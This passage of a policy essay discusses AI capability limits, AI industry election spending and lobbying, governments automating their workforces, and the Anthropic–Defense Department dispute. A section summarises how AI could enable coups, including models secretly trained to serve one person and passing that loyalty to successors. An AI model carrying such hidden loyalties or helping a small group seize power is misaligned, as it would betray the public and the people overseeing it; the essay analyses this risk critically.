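OpenAI proposed that all developers hold back at the same point. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) covered Pachocki's version on 23 November. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made the broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

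Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a language model predicts the next word in a text. It equals *e* raised to the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to pass a specified milestone.

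Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss over time and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss alone makes a poor limit because it doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining, developers could game it, and a cap on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

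Kaplan works for a competitor, but people outside both companies share some of these doubts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a perplexity limit would be good but worse than other options. They point out that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit.

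In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

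Pachocki acknowledged that publishing these numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, such openness makes a race more dangerous. But companies can't keep an agreement about capability unless they can measure it, so the same numbers could either intensify the race or help end it.

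The developers had already signed a weaker joint commitment that autumn. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Better checks might lead a company to hold back a particular model, but none of these measures limits how fast companies may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

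The Accord shows that six rival companies can agree on something within weeks when a president wants them to. That somewhat supports Davidson's view that a few leaders could coordinate if they chose to. Agreeing to slow down is harder because competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit output. Amodei says this is why some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

### Who could dismiss a cautious chief executive?

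Whether the head of an AI company could slow down and keep the job depends partly on who can remove them. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry extra voting rights. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Outside shareholders can't outvote these founders, and both companies could survive years of lower returns from AI. Alphabet alone made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. The founders might still lose researchers or customers if they slowed down, but they can't plausibly say that investors would have replaced them.

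In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. This showed that a board with the formal power to restrain a chief executive could fail to do so if employees and investors disagreed, although the dispute was not simply about speed. It also suggests that a leader whose staff wanted to slow down could survive a good deal of pressure from investors. The letter from 1,100 employees suggests that many staff would want to slow down.

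Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. In 2023 it announced a trust that would eventually elect a majority of the board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. A large enough majority of shareholders could change that arrangement.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported that the offering raised about $81 billion and that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. On those figures, buyers in the offering own only about 5% of the company, too little to force a change of strategy. The money also makes Anthropic less dependent on its next round of investors.

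But a listing adds other pressures, because investors can sell their shares every day, and a falling price makes it harder to pay staff in shares or to buy computing power with new ones. So far the market seems to have tolerated the delay. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put Anthropic's shares about 45% above their offer price on 4 December. Prices move for many reasons, and six weeks is a short delay, but on this evidence Amodei could choose such a delay and keep his post.

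### Promises with an exit

Developers have also weakened earlier promises, citing their rivals. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out the safeguards its models need. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to announce any change publicly.

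In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, whatever its competitors were doing. It dropped that promise in February 2026. TIME, in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), quoted Kaplan as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy still promised a delay in some circumstances, but one condition was that Anthropic's leaders believed the company was ahead in the race.

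In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first. The promise depended on OpenAI recognising a rival as careful enough, and companies that each believe they are the careful one are unlikely to do that.

Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic voluntarily delayed a training run. This counts against the claim that competitors prevent it from slowing down at all. But Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever a competitor gets too close, which the pledge would have prevented. Anthropic would have had less reason to drop the pledge if it had expected to be able to sustain long pauses.

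### Choice, pressure and self-interest

The autumn's events support two readings. One is that developers can choose to slow down, since both large companies stopped some training, Anthropic did so a second time without an incident prompting it, and neither company collapsed. The other is that competitive pressure kept these steps small, which is also why Amodei and OpenAI keep asking for rules that bind everyone.

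Both readings fit if developers can choose to delay a model by weeks or a few months, but not much longer. A leading developer can probably survive a delay of that length. Amodei thinks a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but any one company that waited that long would lose its lead if the others went on. On the second counterfactual question, competition explains much of the speed but not the decision to build. Without rivals, Amodei would probably still build powerful AI, since he expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

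The companies' statements also serve their interests. Anthropic attracts staff and customers partly through its reputation for caution, so a well-publicised delay may make up for some of the losses it causes. Amodei makes both the sacrifice and the competition look larger by describing six weeks as very substantial. OpenAI needed to restore trust after the Hugging Face attack, and a shared limit would hold back its rivals too. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when they announced their summer pauses.

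Each company also has an interest in how the industry measures capability. A cap on perplexity first restrains the company whose models have the lowest perplexity, and it restrains a company less if its strength is reinforcement learning. Altman and Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, a view that suits a company that doesn't want to be broken up or put under public control. The other signatories of the Accord have their own reasons to prefer audits to limits on the speed of development. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so it profits as long as they keep racing, and Google and Meta can use better models to promote their existing products.

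These interests don't make the statements false. OpenAI's case for mandatory rules, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), proposes requirements that would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier but not to start-ups. A company trying only to keep small competitors out would ask for the opposite. OpenAI also endorsed some California bills it had previously declined to support, saying the recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind.

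A firm caught in the layoff trap would welcome a rule that also bound its rivals, and both companies are asking for such rules. But a developer that is ahead could also want a limit on how fast everyone moves, to preserve its lead. Support for rules in general is consistent with either motive. Support for a specific limit that let competitors catch up would be better evidence that a developer isn't just protecting its lead, and its election spending is likely to reveal more than its essays about whether it supports such a limit.

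## Political spending and lobbying against limits on AI companies

Political spending against the rules that constrain AI companies is the conduct closest to what Bermeo called executive aggrandizement. Spending millions of dollars to oppose a law is deliberate, whereas a company that replaces its staff may weaken a union without meaning to.

### How wealth could weaken the rules

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people with AI to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would let them become richer still. They cite the tobacco industry as a precedent, since it influenced both governments and public opinion for decades. They also expect companies to try harder to get around rules that cost them more.

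For this loop to work, AI has to make its owners rich, and they have to give some of the money to lobbyists and election campaigns. Friendly candidates then have to win, or unfriendly ones become more cautious, so that legislators weaken the rules or decline to pass new ones. The companies then earn more, which can help pay for the next campaign. These donors are following their incentives, as Kulveit and colleagues say, but they also pick a target and pay to defeat it.

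The cryptocurrency industry's experience is some evidence that the loop can work. Its main super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), Fairshake, spent heavily on the 2024 elections. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) puts the spending at $200 million and credits it with a major law on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency. But the new president and many members of Congress already favoured the industry, so a similar law might have passed anyway.

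### Who paid, and what they wanted

Leading the Future, the larger of the two main AI super PAC networks, started in August 2025. It copies Fairshake's model and shares a strategist with it, according to *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's Citation Needed tracker of technology money. One of its super PACs, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. An affiliated non-profit doesn't have to name its donors.

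The network's super PACs reported raising $80.8 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. These four people supplied about 93% of the money. The network says it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, a figure that may include pledges or money held by the non-profit.

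OpenAI said that Brockman was acting in a personal capacity, according to *AI巨头豪掷数千万美元布局美国选举* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Brockman has written that supporting AI doesn't mean opposing regulation. Almost all of the disclosed money came from the private fortunes of people who gain when AI companies become more valuable, not from an AI company's revenue.

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group can't use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. The gifts may still help candidates indirectly, because if they pay for the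 group's educational work, it can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

The two networks disagree less than their attacks on each other suggest. Both told CNBC that they want some regulation. Leading the Future wants a "broad, national, consistent framework", and at its launch promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", as Fortune (2025) reported. Public First Action wants AI companies to disclose more, and it opposes overriding state laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them (Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, 2026). Its head, the former congressman Brad Carson, accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws. The networks mainly disagree over how strict the federal rules should be and whether states may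 go further in the meantime.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

According to Sledge, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had helped write the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, and was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan.

Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Citation Needed shows that this was nearly all the money the network spent against any candidate that cycle. The rest of its spending, about $29 million, went to supporting candidates. Most of the other money in the Bores race came from Public First, which backed him. Rogelberg, in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), counts $19 million for Bores and $8 million against, a tally that apparently includes other groups that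 favour regulation.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. It's hard to credit Leading the Future with the result, since Lasher was already the favourite and had the support of former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who put in $10 million. The network didn't get a friendlier congressman either, since Lasher said on election night that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company and promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

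Defeating Bores may not have been the spending's only purpose. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". The signal is that legislators who promote AI regulation without the industry's input can expect attacks. If it works, some bills will never be introduced, and election results won't show that effect. But Public First's spending sends the opposite signal, that legislators who take on the industry will get financial support. Carson says he has seen more AI bills introduced in Congress, though he has an interest in saying so.

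Before the RAISE Act became law, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. The Leading the Future network then supported the final version but still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter one, according to CNBC. Defeating him could not change the law, which the network had already accepted, and could only affect who writes the next one.

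### New companies in Delaware

Super PACs have to report whom they pay. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which works for stricter enforcement of election law, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission were improperly hiding payments. Its *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* reports that Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to a new company, Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses (Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). By late October the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading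 the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis.

The complaint alleges that other firms did the work and that the super PACs broke the law by hiding those firms' names. The super PACs did, however, disclose their own donors. The Campaign Legal Center suggests that advertising firms may not have wanted the public to know that they worked against AI regulation or for both parties. If so, the network expected its work to be unpopular, but that doesn't show whether its donors wanted power, profit or better policy.

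### The November results

Headlines about the midterms often combined AI with cryptocurrency. White, in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), puts the two industries' joint spending at $250 million, about $170 million of it from cryptocurrency groups. Stan, in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The most expensive failed campaign of the year was the cryptocurrency industry's $64 million effort against Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

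The table shows only the AI money, for competitive November races that White covers in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Some of this money went to primaries for the same seats. The South Carolina figure is from Citation Needed's later count. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stricter regulation.

| Race | AI spending | Outcome |
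|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques | Marques lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
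| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Hinson lost |

Every candidate in the table is a Republican, and Democrats won control of Congress, so many of these candidates might have lost even without AI money in the race. AI was still an issue in some places. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and on election night voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. In October Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

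However, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Its primary record looked strong, with 25 of its 28 candidates winning by early July and only one losing. White argues that cryptocurrency groups back near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their win rates, and the same motives would explain Leading the Future's choices. If its support influences how those winners vote on AI bills, the network may have gained more influence than its losses suggest, but this won't be clear until they vote.

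### What companies report spending on lobbyists

Lobbyists can influence the wording of particular bills, and companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which lobbies on many issues besides AI, reported about $24 million for 2024.

Those lobbying figures are from before either AI network existed. They are also much smaller than the election spending. Leading the Future spent $37.3 million on candidates, about twenty times what OpenAI reported for lobbying in 2024. The disclosures list the bills and topics lobbyists worked on but not which side they took, so they can't show how much of the money went toward weakening rules and how much toward strengthening them. They also leave out lobbying of state governments, where legislators have written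 many of the rules.

### Overriding state laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the measure, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November Republicans were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although a president can't repeal state laws by order.

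On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a more moderate draft bill. It would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

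The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC in July that state laws were "hurting innovation" and that overriding them would be "the foundation of anything we do". But Republicans had already failed several times to do so, and CNBC thought no AI bill was likely to pass in 2026. Any bill still unfinished in January lapses, and Democrats will control the next Congress, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). The Democrat Ted Lieu described "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing", which does not rule out an override that comes with federal rules.

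The companies say they want federal law to override state AI rules because a patchwork of state rules could slow the development of AI (Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million*, 2026). This concern has some merit. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or satisfy several conflicting sets of rules. Even a company that wanted strict regulation could reasonably prefer a single national law to separate state laws.

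However, someone who objects only to the patchwork of state laws should accept even a strict national law, while someone who objects to being constrained should want a lax one or none. Leading the Future's support for the final RAISE Act doesn't show which is true of its donors, because Hochul's changes made the law both weaker and more like California's. Its support would be more informative if a governor had brought two states into line by raising the penalties in one of them. Supporting the June draft would also have been some evidence of good faith, since that draft included audits. Overriding state laws without setting any federal rules, as the provision the Senate removed in 2025 would have done, would end the patchwork by leaving developers with hardly any rules.

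### Does competition explain the lobbying?

Lobbying gives a company a competitive advantage when that company alone benefits. If one developer wins an exemption that its rivals don't get, it has lower costs and may grow faster, so competition may gradually select for companies that are good at lobbying.

A law that loosens limits on every AI company at once leaves each company about where it was relative to its rivals, so rivalry gives a company little reason to pay for it. If anything, each company should try to let others pay, because it benefits either way. Suppose an industry has ten equal companies, and a lobbying campaign would save the industry $5 for every dollar spent. A company that paid for the campaign alone would get back only 50 cents on the dollar, so it would do better to leave the campaign to the other nine.

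The sums at stake in AI are so large that free-riding may hardly matter. If lighter rules raise the value of a $1 trillion company by a hundredth of a percent, it gains $100 million. It could pay for all of Leading the Future's spending on candidates and still come out well ahead, even if its rivals paid nothing. Venture capital firms have a further reason to pay because they can own shares in many AI companies and so collect more of the total benefit. That may be part of why the largest donors to Leading the Future were investors.

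A monopolist would have the strongest reason to lobby for lighter rules, since it would receive the whole benefit. So the donors would probably have wanted lighter rules even if they had no rivals, and competition between AI companies poorly explains lobbying that helps them all.

Lighter rules for all American developers would still help them compete with Chinese ones, and Leading the Future presents its cause partly as a contest with China. Rules can also burden some companies more than others. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, said of the AI companies that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (quoted in Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026). Some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of supporting regulation for this reason. If they are right, Anthropic is seeking power differently from an aggrandizer,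 because the rules it supports would bind Anthropic too.

The two camps also react to each other. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic hadn't promoted state AI laws, and Public First's founders created it to oppose Leading the Future. In the Bores race the two networks spent $21.3 million and neither got what it wanted. Each camp may now feel it can't stop spending while the other continues, much as the firms in the layoff trap can't stop automating. That would explain why the sums grew, though the donors chose their sides because of their own aims.

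No donor was forced to take part. OpenAI says Brockman's gift was a personal matter, so it could hardly have dismissed him for not giving. Amodei, who runs one of OpenAI's closest competitors, gave to the other side. On the first counterfactual question, another person in Brockman's post could certainly have acted differently and kept the job.

### Changing a rule and disabling the rule-makers

Leading the Future meets several of the conditions for an aggrandizer. Its leaders can make decisions, its donors had alternatives, and they planned the campaign well in advance, following a model that had worked for another industry. The state laws it wants to override are checks on companies that its donors own or run. Without those checks, the donors would have had much less reason to spend money on the campaign.

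Lobbying against a law nearly always targets a check, and some checks are badly designed. A bakers' association that lobbies against a flour tax is also targeting a check. If that were enough to make a group an aggrandizer, almost every trade association would be one, and the word would be useless. Erdoğan's government went further by gaining power over the judges who could have blocked its next law.

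The AI campaign's spending against Bores and its push for preemption resemble that more closely. The spending could make other legislators afraid to write AI laws. Preemption would bar all fifty state legislatures from passing them, including those that haven't yet considered any.

Neither the spending nor the lobbying has achieved much so far. Bores lost, but to a candidate with similar views on AI, and Congress has repeatedly declined to override the states. The donors hold no public office, so they have to persuade people who do. Elected aggrandizers also need votes in parliament, but Erdoğan led the majority party. Leading the Future has only scattered allies in two parties, and they are free to ignore it. Even the Trump administration, which has mostly opposed AI regulation, held up the release of new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, according to 金融界. Public First's money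 is another obstacle, because much of it comes from people who work in AI or profit from it.

Leading the Future most clearly fails the condition that each step should make the next one easier. The network ended the elections with about $20 million left, a less friendly Congress and a public more hostile to data centres. A three-year ban on state AI laws could change that. During the ban, AI companies would keep growing, and more employers and government agencies would depend on their products. States that tried to regulate AI afterwards would face richer opponents, whatever the donors had intended.

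## Governments that automate their own functions

A government doesn't need lobbyists to change the rules that bind it, and it commands the police and the army. It can therefore engage in executive aggrandizement in the literal sense.

### Why governments adopt AI

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why states will hand their work to AI. The first is rivalry with other states, since a country that relies on people for its defence or economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't. The second is efficiency, because AI can process more information than officials, works at night and may eventually cost less. The third is greater control. Human officials can build their own followings, take bribes or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, and AI systems would do none of this "if successfully controlled".

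Kulveit and colleagues list both efficiency and control as incentives for governments to automate, but a leader who automates for control is doing what aggrandizers do. A finance minister who only wants taxes collected quickly and cheaply would be just as happy with human staff who could do that. If the minister wants staff who can't object, however, the aim is to remove a check on power.

The same purchase can serve all three purposes. Police can use a camera system to find both thieves and protesters, so a minister who wants it to find protesters can truthfully justify it as a way to catch thieves.

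### People who can refuse an order

Kulveit and colleagues think soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. If it mistreats them or the people they come from, they may stage a coup or stand aside while someone else does. They can also refuse particular orders. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent in troops. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

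A government can remove this check long before it replaces everyone. Suppose a ruler needs 600 of 1,000 police officers to break up a protest, and replaces some of the 1,000 with machines that always obey.

| Officers replaced | Officers left | How many of them must obey | Share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| 250 | 750 | 350 | 47% |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 600 | 400 | 0 | 0% |

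Suppose a ruler needs 600 members of a 1,000-member force to carry out an order. If machines replace half the force, the ruler needs only the 100 most loyal officers. If machines replace 600, the remaining 400 officers can all refuse without stopping the order, although the force still looks fairly human from the outside.

Civil servants usually refuse an order by asking for a legal opinion, working slowly, telling a journalist or resigning. If an AI system processes welfare claims, somebody could instruct it to reject a certain group of claimants, and there might be no clerk to notice.

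But AI doesn't have to obey every order. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, and a government could require its systems to refuse unlawful orders. This would preserve the check in another form, controlled by whoever decides what the AI refuses.

### Coups with few helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the most deliberate version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to help, or at least not to resist. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would let a very small group seize power without that cooperation.

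"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The simplest is loyalty to one person. A head of state could insist that military and administrative AI obey them personally instead of the law or the chain of command. The second is secret loyalty. Someone at an AI developer could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone, and the model could pass that loyalty on if it helps build its successors. The third is exclusive access. A few people who control the best AI could have the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists and hackers before anyone else does.

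Different kinds of plotter could use these mechanisms. The summary of Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes a military coup, a private group that builds its own armed force, and "autocratisation", in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Autocratisation is what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, carried out with more powerful tools.

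Most people might lose their influence through either a coup or gradual disempowerment, but a coup has somebody who plans it and ends up with the power. Removing that person beforehand would prevent the coup, at least for a while, whereas removing one minister who automates a tax office would probably change little.

Automation adopted without any intent to seize power can also make a later coup much easier. A defence ministry might automate its logistics, then its drones and then its command systems, each time for sound military reasons. Twenty years later, a president could discover that five people are enough to run the whole army.

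No one has carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials in large numbers. The argument is still useful for judging motives, because a well-meaning government might justify an automated army on grounds of rivalry or efficiency, but it has no need for one that is loyal to a single person.

### Does rivalry speed up adoption?

There is historical evidence that rivalry matters. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tried to explain why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They studied twenty important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries, using more than 90,000 yearly observations of how fast use per person grew.

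Their argument starts from the fact that most countries get nearly all their new technology from abroad, so adoption depends on whether the government lets it in. Established industries, and workers who fear for their jobs, usually press the government to keep it out. Leaders can give in to this pressure fairly safely when power is concentrated in a few states. As power becomes more dispersed, resisting technology becomes riskier because every state has more reason to worry about attack or coercion.

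Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster when power among states was less concentrated, after allowing for differences between countries and between technologies. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, and governments' policies for promoting technology were related to their worries about foreign competition.

This supports Dafoe's view that competition pushes societies to adopt what technology makes possible. But tractors and telephones mostly changed what farmers and firms did, and rarely replaced police officers or judges. The study also explains worldwide waves of adoption, so it can't show that any particular government had no choice. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate that lobbying by threatened interests accounts for half of the variation in how technology spreads, which suggests that domestic politics also has a large influence.

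The finding also does not clearly imply that governments will rush to adopt AI now. Power is fairly concentrated in a world where the United States and China hold most of it, so on this theory the pressure on other governments should be weaker than it would be among eight evenly matched powers.

MacInnes and co-authors (2024) argue more broadly that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people" (quoted by Kulveit and colleagues). A technology that looks beneficial can therefore make people worse off if it gives an advantage to states that treat their people badly. Dafoe is a co-author, so the paper develops his theory and isn't independent support for it.

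When the strongest armies needed huge numbers of motivated soldiers and the factories to supply them, rulers had reason to educate people and extend political rights. Competition between states then favoured those that treated their citizens fairly well. If the strongest armies come to consist mostly of machines, ignoring citizens will put a state at less of a disadvantage, and competition may stop protecting them.

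"Mandatory" is a strong word, though, given how long Qing China's rulers tolerated military weakness. Competition can also make mandatory only what is effective against other states, and that does not obviously include reading citizens' messages.

### The US civil service

In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14210, directing agencies to prepare for large-scale layoffs and, with some exceptions, to hire no more than one person for every four who left. He gave efficiency as the reason, citing "waste, bloat, and insularity". That April the White House budget office, in its memorandum M-25-21, told agencies to speed up their use of AI. It also required human oversight and a way to appeal where a system could seriously affect people's rights.

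The US federal civilian workforce shrank by about a tenth in 2025. AI directly caused little of this. Many of those who left had accepted paid leave in exchange for resigning, and the offer did not depend on whether AI could do their work. The cuts may still lead to more automation later, because an agency that has lost staff has more reason to buy AI.

Another order, from Trump's first day back in office, more directly affected officials' ability to refuse. It moved officials who influence policy into a category with far less protection against dismissal. The government's personnel office later estimated that this category would cover about 50,000 posts. These officials don't have to support the president personally, but they can be fired for failing to carry out his policies faithfully. Supporters argue that voters choose a president and that unelected staff shouldn't obstruct the result.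 That is a serious argument, but the order still makes refusal riskier for officials.

The courts and Congress slowed these changes only slightly. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let agencies go ahead with planning layoffs while lawsuits continued, without deciding whether the plans were legal. Congress later reversed the layoffs made during that autumn's government shutdown and barred new ones until the end of January 2026.

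Foreign rivalry hardly explains either order. Trump's predecessor had strengthened the same job protections in 2024, so a president clearly has room to choose.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was about whether a supplier may refuse certain uses of its product. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

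In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

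On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might instead declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

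Hegseth's stated reason was that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, added in a memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

About a dozen agencies, including the Treasury and the personnel office, started cutting off Claude within roughly a week of Trump's post ordering them to, some of them on the same day. A court later found that the order was unlawful retaliation. The human officials at these agencies could have asked for a legal opinion first. Changing a software supplier is far less serious than firing on a crowd, but the episode suggests that people in government refuse orders less often than the argument about refusal seems to require.

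Two courts have since reached different results, partly because they applied different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. The day after Hegseth formally labelled the company a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

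In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department, under a law with a broader definition of risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The military will want newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic decides how to train them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

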